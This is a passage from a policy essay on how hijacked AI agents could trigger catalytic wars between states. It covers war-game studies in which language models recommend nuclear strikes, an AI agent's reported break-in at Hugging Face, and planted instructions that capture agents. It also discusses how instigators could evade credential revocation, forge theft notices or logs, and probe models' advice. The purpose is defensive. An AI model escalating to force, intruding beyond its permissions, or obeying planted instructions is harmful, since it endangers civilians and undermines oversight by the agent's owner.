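Governments may increasingly ask AI models what to do in a crisis, and in 2026 several researchers tested how models would respond. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

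At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side threatened or carried out a nuclear attack, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate rose from zero to 75%. This fits Schelling's view of haste, but the deadlines were part of particular crisis scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features.

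The games also included accidents, in which the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that model. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began this way, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a large nuclear campaign in the other. An owner whose agent has been captured by a third party has a similar problem, because the target sees the attack but not that the owner didn't intend it.

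But the accidents hid only the intention behind an action. It was always clear which state had acted, and no third party was trying to deceive the models. The games also gave the models reasons to take risks. Losing meant defeat for their state, and in one scenario the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. The results come from 21 games played by three models that their makers have since replaced, so they cannot establish what current models, let alone human leaders, would do in a real crisis.

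A much larger test found less support for using nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios. Varying the countries and wording produced 9,514 questions, and each model answered every question five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the 76 crisis scenarios, no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers. Depending on the model, 8% to 22% of answers recommended threatening to use them.

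When asked each crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. Models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Telling a model that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by between 4 and 8 percentage points.

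Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice questions had no option to ask for more information, consult allies or send a private message. Those are the choices that matter most to a victim of a staged attack. Their study also had no human answers for comparison. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

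Small changes to a model's instructions can greatly change how often it recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional nuclear power in the last round of a game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons, so launching guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. When the model's side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the English prompt also told it to reason in English, the rate was 93%, and when the prompt told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Five other models recommended launching in most runs in every language.

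Because launching was the winning move by design and the prompt did not mention civilians or morality, these rates are a poor guide to what a model would advise a real government. They are more useful as a warning that a model's advice can be partly predicted. An instigator that knew which model a government consulted, and roughly how officials worded their questions, could run the same test thousands of times. It would not know what the model would recommend in a particular crisis, but it could learn which kinds of evidence made the model more likely to recommend a strike.

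### What nuclear powers have promised

By late 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (all but Israel and North Korea) had said in some form that humans would stay in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements.

| State | Statement | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
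| United States | Report to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Russia | Report to the same conference, 2026 | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role |
| China | Joint affirmation with the United States, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
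| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Human political control at all times |
| France | Joint paper with the United States and the United Kingdom, August 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on use |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Nuclear decisions remain under human control |
| Pakistan | Response to a UN resolution on military AI | Support for the principle of meaningful human control over nuclear use |

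The latest promise covers more than nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Much would depend on what counts as "major". An automatic cyberattack in reply to a staged one might not count, although it could be the first step towards an operation that did.

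The promises also differ in strength. SIPRI (2026) notes that the United States speaks of human control over nuclear decisions but only of human judgement over the use of conventional weapons. The promises have no agreed definitions and no means of enforcement. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the principle of human control necessary but insufficient, because AI could leave commanders less time to think and give them a ready-made list that omits better options.

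A leader could keep all seven commitments in the table and still order a strike on the wrong country if forged evidence had misled the advisers and their software. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* calls for human approval by leaders who know which assessments came from AI, can challenge them, and have both the authority and the time to disregard them. None of the seven commitments guarantees that time.

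## Measures that could stop a staged attack from becoming a war

Two rulings by the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, dealt with responsibility for attacks when nobody could prove who had carried them out. The states involved were in positions similar to those of an AI agent's owner and the agent's victim. Albania lost a case over mines that it may not have laid. The United States failed to justify two strikes on Iran, partly because it could not show that Iran had attacked first.

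### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters near the Greek island of Corfu, and 44 sailors died. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found a field of 22 mines there. Britain argued mainly that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's agreement. Its key witness had seen mines being loaded onto two ships at a Yugoslav port, and the ships sailed about four days before the explosions.

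The International Court of Justice (1949) found this evidence insufficient. It held that such a grave charge required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here", and it never established who laid the mines.

The Court still held Albania responsible, because it concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. Albania had watched the channel closely since May, when its guns fired towards two British cruisers. The minelayers would have needed at least two hours and passed about 500 metres from the shore. When the Court's experts sent a blacked-out motor boat past the coast on a moonless night, observers at a lookout post could see and hear it. On the day of the explosions, Albanian lookouts reported the warships almost two hours before the first explosion. Afterwards, Albania protested against the British minesweeping but not against the mines,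 and it held no inquiry.

The judges allowed a victim state to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because it can seldom investigate inside another country, but that evidence had to leave no reasonable doubt. They did not assume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory, and they refused to shift the burden of proof to Albania just because it controlled the waters. They also held that a state asked to explain such an act cannot simply reply that it knows nothing.

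An owner that discovers the capture of one of its agents and keeps quiet would be in much the same position as Albania. An owner that was only careless, for example by leaving its keys unprotected, is in a different position because it may have no idea that there is anything to warn about, as OpenAI had none for weeks after the Medicare breach. Inferring knowledge from watchfulness may also work less well for agents. Guards could hardly miss a ship laying mines for two hours, but one hijacked copy among thousands may look like it is doing normal work. An owner that says it monitors every agent would also find it harder to plead ignorance, so this inference could put owners that monitor well at a disadvantage.

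### Stolen tools and bribed officials

Whether a state is legally responsible for what its captured agent did may depend on what lawyers compare the agent to. Lawyers usually start with the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished in 2001, but these articles do not mention AI agents.

If an agent is like a stolen tool, its owner is probably not responsible for the attack. The CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, publishes worked legal examples. In one of them, *Scenario 07*, somebody steals hacking tools from State A's intelligence services, and State B's military later uses them in a destructive campaign. In 2017, North Korean and Russian hackers similarly used an attack method that had leaked from the NSA. The centre's lawyers consider it unrealistic to attribute State B's attack to State A. State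 A might have breached a duty of "due diligence", which requires a state to act when it knows somebody is using its territory to do serious harm abroad. But governments disagree about whether this duty is binding in cyberspace, and the lawyers think a breach would be hard to show because the theft is only a remote cause of the damage.

This reasoning fits stolen weights better than a hijacked copy, because a hijacked copy attacks from the owner's machines and the owner can switch it off. If the duty is binding, it would probably apply once the owner knew or should have known about the hijacking, but it would not require the owner to prevent every theft.

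The owner is more likely to be held responsible if the agent is like an official. A state answers for what its officials do in an official capacity, even when they disobey orders. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a military officer who uses official systems to disable another country's power grid without permission. A footnote in a United Nations collection of the articles and related rulings covers a closer case, in which one state bribes another state's official to perform an official act. The bribing state is responsible, but the official's own state may also have to answer to a third country.

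A victim could argue that an agent following planted instructions resembles a bribed official, because it used the owner's authority and systems. The owner could reply that software is not a person and that nobody in its government decided anything. No international court has settled the question.

If the agent belongs to a company, the company's government is responsible for the attack only in narrower circumstances, such as when the government directed or controlled that particular operation. Chen and colleagues say that giving the company money or tools is not enough, and warn that AI can obscure the human decisions on which these rules depend. National law has a similar gap. *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox, who reports and who answers* (2026), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer written after the Hugging Face break-in, concluded that victims had the same reporting duties as before,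 but that it was less clear who answers for an agent's acts.

### Two strikes on Iran's oil platforms

On 16 October 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. Three days later the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms. In April 1988 an American frigate, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, struck a mine, and four days later the United States attacked more platforms and destroyed two Iranian frigates. Iran suggested that Iraq might have been behind both incidents, arguing that Iraq had an interest in bringing other countries into the war. This comes close to accusing Iraq of a catalytic attack.

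The International Court of Justice (2003) did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq was responsible, because the United States had used force and therefore had to prove that Iran had attacked it. The United States had no fragments of the missile, its satellite pictures were unclear, and its Kuwaiti eyewitness had made his statement ten years later. The evidence about the mine was better, because navies had found other mines nearby with serial numbers matching those on mines from an Iranian ship. The judges called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and noted that both sides in the war had been laying mines.

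An agent's credentials, like those serial numbers, show whose agent it was but not who was using it. However, somebody can lay a captured mine far from its owner, while a hijacked copy of an agent may be running in the owner's data centre during the attack. A court might treat that location as stronger evidence that the owner was responsible, and in a staged attack that conclusion would be wrong.

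The ruling came 16 years after the first strike. The United States did not have to pay anything, because the judges also found that it had not breached the freedom-of-commerce clause under which Iran was suing. An angry, frightened cabinet will not worry much about losing a case 16 years later, but its legal advisers can still cite the ruling before a strike when they ask what evidence the government could produce in public.

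A milder response is also risky if the victim has the wrong target. Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts, such as breaking a trade agreement, that a state may take to make another state stop a wrong or repair the damage. They cannot involve force, must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, and may be directed only at the state responsible. A victim that misjudges who was responsible has acted at its own risk and may owe compensation, even if its mistake was sincere. The victim would normally also have to offer to negotiate and demand that the other state stop, which would give an innocent owner a chance to explain.

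Lawyers disagree about how much an accuser has to prove outside a courtroom. Chen and colleagues, two Chinese and two European lawyers, were divided on this question. The Chinese lawyers thought the victim should generally produce the evidence even in a direct dispute between two states, while the Europeans wanted to confine the formal burden of proof to courts and tribunals. The Chinese lawyers' rule would let other countries check the evidence for forgery, but the victim might have to reveal how its spies obtained it.

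Law offers less protection against war once the victim has struck the wrong country with missiles. That country could then claim self-defence when it hit back, so the retaliation that leads to war might be lawful even though the victim's strike was not.

### Cutting off the captured copy

If an owner revokes a captured copy's credentials quickly enough, the attack does too little damage to start a war. The hackers who cut power in western Ukraine in December 2015 had spent months inside the power companies' networks, which would have been plenty of time to revoke credentials. An agent may not need months, since OpenAI's agent got into Hugging Face over a weekend.

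Shutting down a captured agent could weaken the owner's defenses, because an owner that can't tell which copy was captured has to stop them all, including those defending its own networks. In a May 2026 report cited by the law and policy site Just Security, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warned that operators could lose control of highly capable hacking agents, including through exploitation by adversaries. Such agents would be the most urgent to switch off, but a government might also be least willing to lose them.

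An instigator could adapt by using the agent's credentials only once, to install other software at the victim's power company. Revoking the credentials would not remove that software. The instigator could also prepare everything else first, then capture the copy and attack within minutes.

### Reporting a theft before anyone attacks

A theft notice states that somebody has stolen a particular agent and describes it in enough detail for others to recognise it. The notice makes the victim of an attack by that agent less likely to blame its owner. A notice sent before the attack is much more credible than one sent afterwards, because an owner who was planning the attack would seldom have reason to send one early. It would alert the victim, who might strengthen its defences, and the owner would have to choose in advance which agent to use.

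Suppose that without any word from the owner, the victim would be 80% sure that the owner had ordered the attack. An innocent owner notices the capture in time and reports it in 30% of cases, while a guilty owner falsely reports a capture before the attack in 3%. These figures are invented.

| What the owner did before the attack | Chance if innocent | Chance if guilty | Victim's belief that the owner is guilty |
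|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the theft | 30% | 3% | 29% |
| Reported nothing | 70% | 97% | 85% |
| Reported the theft, after false reports have become common | 30% | 15% | 67% |

By comparison, the denial after the attack in the earlier example lowered the victim's belief only from 80% to 79%. The second row shows a drawback of making such notices customary. The more often honest owners report thefts, the more suspicious an owner looks when it reports nothing, even if it never noticed the capture.

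An owner that notices the theft may still stay silent. If the stolen agent was probing a rival's networks, giving notice would reveal that. It would also show the thief that the owner was watching, and establish the date from which the owner had to act on what it knew. Owners also like to finish investigating before they admit anything. OpenAI identified its models as the intruders only ten days after the weekend of the attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. By then Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, although its chief executive said after OpenAI's announcement that he saw "no malicious intent", The Record reported. A government whose capital had lost power might not have waited ten days or concluded that there was no malicious intent.

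The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar duty in 1971, when they promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. A government that reported a lost bomb had to admit a failure, but it did not have to disclose its spying.

A guilty owner could use the reporting system to create an alibi by reporting an agent stolen in March and attacking with it in May. Baliga and colleagues mention this general trick, in which a state avoids blame by pretending that somebody else has imitated it. To avoid alerting the victim, the owner might give a neutral body a sealed notice to be opened only after an attack. It could even submit a sealed notice for every agent it had and later open whichever one it needed.

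The neutral body could make this harder by publishing how many notices each owner has filed, and by accepting a notice only if the owner has revoked the agent's credentials. A guilty owner would then have to explain how the thief attacked with credentials that no longer worked. The owner could still claim that the thief used stolen weights, which nobody can revoke.

Instigators could also evade or abuse theft notices. One could attack within an hour of capturing an agent, before the owner noticed the theft and issued a notice. Another could forge a notice in the owner's name and then attack. When the owner disowned the notice, the victim might think the owner had issued it as a clumsy alibi.

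### Sharing logs and investigating together

An owner can seal its logs by giving hashes of them to an outside party and still keep most of the contents secret. If it arranges the hashes in a tree, it can disclose a single entry and prove that the entry was in the sealed log without revealing the others. For a log of a million entries, the proof consists of about 20 hashes.

The agent's owner could show the planted instruction in the sealed logs while hiding the list of security holes in its own networks. But a guilty owner could show a planted instruction and hide an official's approval of the attack, so someone both governments trust would have to read the rest of the logs. The instigator could also try to delete its instruction before the logs are next sealed, or add a fake approval from an official. Sealing the logs every minute instead of every hour would leave it less time to do either.

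Joint investigation goes further because each side adds evidence the other lacks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's final account of the July break-in. This is a small precedent, since the two companies were on good terms and OpenAI had already admitted that the agent was its own.

In 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Britain and Russia came close to war, but instead gave the case to a commission of admirals from five countries. The commission reported four months later that no torpedo boats had been there, and Russia paid compensation. The admirals had an easier task than investigators of a captured agent would, because everyone knew which fleet had fired.

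A joint investigation helps correct the victim's suspicion and gives it a respectable reason not to retaliate yet. Both governments have to reveal secrets, since the owner must open its systems and the victim must show what it can detect. An instigator that is a respected neutral country might even get a seat on the investigating commission.

### Asking the other side to sit still

Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in 1963, and in 2013 they agreed on a direct line for cyber incidents. A hotline lets the victim of an attack ask for an explanation before deciding whether to retaliate. It is cheap to build but embarrassing to use, since an owner may have to tell a rival that it has lost control of a weapon. It also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American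 counterpart.

An instigator could try to impersonate one side on a hotline. In 2008, a man pretending to be India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president, exploiting the fear that a hotline is meant to calm. A hotline therefore needs codes that both sides have exchanged in advance to verify callers, and it should not run through networks that either side's AI agents can reach.

Schelling considered what two governments should tell each other after an accident or a third party's mischief. He thought that even if they could not find out what had happened, they could verify that neither was treating it as the start of a war. One government might inform the other of the incident, ask it to wait "until the dust settles", and explain how it was interpreting the event. This approach suits an attack by a captured agent unusually well, because the victim does not have to believe the owner's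 denial. If the victim can see that no second attack is coming, it has time to examine the evidence.

Schelling also worried about how to end an alert once both sides have prepared for war, because whichever stands down first is briefly exposed. He proposed what he called a synchronised relaxation, following a schedule that each side had thought about beforehand. If both stood down a tenth of their forces at a time, for example, the side that moved first would never be more than a tenth behind. During this period, each side might accept inspections that it would normally refuse. He also suggested keeping observers on standby, whom a country could invite to check that it was not about to attack.

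He recognised that observers might also help an enemy choose targets. AI agents are harder to monitor than bombers on a runway, because a government can restart a thousand agents minutes after an observer has watched it switch them off. Observers would do more good at missile bases and airfields, where preparations for a larger war are hard to hide. An instigator that knew about a planned stand-down could also stage another attack during it.

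### Evidence that the attacker could not plant

A state could decide in advance not to retaliate with force unless it has evidence from outside the attacked network, such as an intercepted order. Military preparations by the suspected attacker would also count, because a government that has ordered an attack on a rival's capital will probably expect retaliation and prepare for it.

In the earlier worked example, evidence from the network left the victim 86% sure of the owner's guilt. Suppose that the victim also finds supporting evidence elsewhere after half of the attacks that the owner ordered, and that an instigator manages to fake such evidence one time in ten. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, a victim that has both should be

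(0.018 × 0.5) / (0.018 × 0.5 + 0.003 × 0.1) = 0.009 / 0.0093 ≈ 97%

sure. The chance that a staged attack produces enough evidence for retaliation falls to a tenth of what it was. But half the guilty owners who would have faced retaliation now escape it, at least for a while, and the victim has to live with that.

The rule also favours countries with good intelligence services. A victim without well-placed spies might break into the owner's networks to look for proof, as the victim state does in CCDCOE's *Scenario 05* after the suspect refuses to cooperate. The break-in may be unlawful. In the Corfu case, Britain argued that it had swept Albanian waters for mines partly to secure them as evidence, but the International Court of Justice ruled that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. An owner already expecting retaliation could also mistake the search for the start of it.

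An instigator could adapt by also planting the supporting evidence, such as a fabricated recording of the owner's generals discussing the attack. It would then have to deceive two sets of investigators with consistent stories, and the victim could ask for a kind of evidence that nobody had announced in advance.

Requiring human approval also acts on the decision to retaliate. It slows the response and perhaps gives up some of the deterrence that comes from a threat nobody can call off. It works better if the official has time and can consult someone who has not relied on the same evidence. The instigator would naturally try to increase the pressure to act, for example by blacking out a second city while the cabinet is still discussing the first. The agent's owner can also require an official to confirm the agent's most dangerous actions before they take effect. The instigator would then need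 to disguise the attack as a routine test to get it approved.

### Retaliating hard or holding back

*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, uses their theory of uncertain attribution to advise the United States. It begins with a hypothetical case in which Iranians steal fighter-jet plans by working through a Chinese server. The United States blames China and paralyses its military networks for a week. China retaliates against Washington's electricity grid, several people die in a heat wave, and an American missile kills two dozen Chinese coders.

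One proposal is for a government to retaliate more forcefully than usual when it is clear who attacked, and less forcefully when it is not. The government would commit to this in advance through public declarations, treaties and standing military orders, because leaders may be tempted to do something else after an attack. Under this proposal, the threat should focus on the adversaries who are easiest to deter, meaning those whose attacks are easy to trace and who would suffer most from retaliation. If those adversaries attack less, they become less plausible suspects, and other attackers find it harder to avoid suspicion.

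One objection to retaliating only on clear evidence is that attackers will learn to leave ambiguous evidence. Suppose an attacker gains 30 from an attack and loses 100 if the victim retaliates, so only a risk of retaliation above 30% deters it. The victim retaliates whenever the evidence is clear and never when it is ambiguous. If 40% of attacks leave clear evidence, the risk of retaliation is 40% and the attacker is deterred. If the attacker takes more care and leaves clear evidence only 20% of the time, the risk falls to 20% and it attacks.

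Baliga and colleagues recommend that victims retaliate less after ambiguous attacks, but still retaliate sometimes. In this example, the victim would deter the careful attacker again by retaliating after slightly more than one ambiguous attack in eight, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. A government could hardly choose at random when to fire missiles, but it could respond to an ambiguous attack with something milder, such as limited sanctions. However, in the theory behind their advice, Baliga and colleagues found that giving the victim a weaker weapon can encourage attacks, because an uncertain victim may use it instead of a stronger one. A government that fears a catalytic war might accept more attacks so that any mistaken retaliation does less damage.

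Captured agents expose a different weakness in the policy, which relies on clear evidence usually being right. A captured agent can leave very clear evidence against an owner that ordered nothing, and the victim would then respond most forcefully when the instigator wanted it to. To avoid this, evidence would have to count as clear only if it showed who gave the order, not just whose agent it was. Governments seldom get such evidence quickly, so an owner that had ordered the attack could expect to go unpunished for weeks or months.
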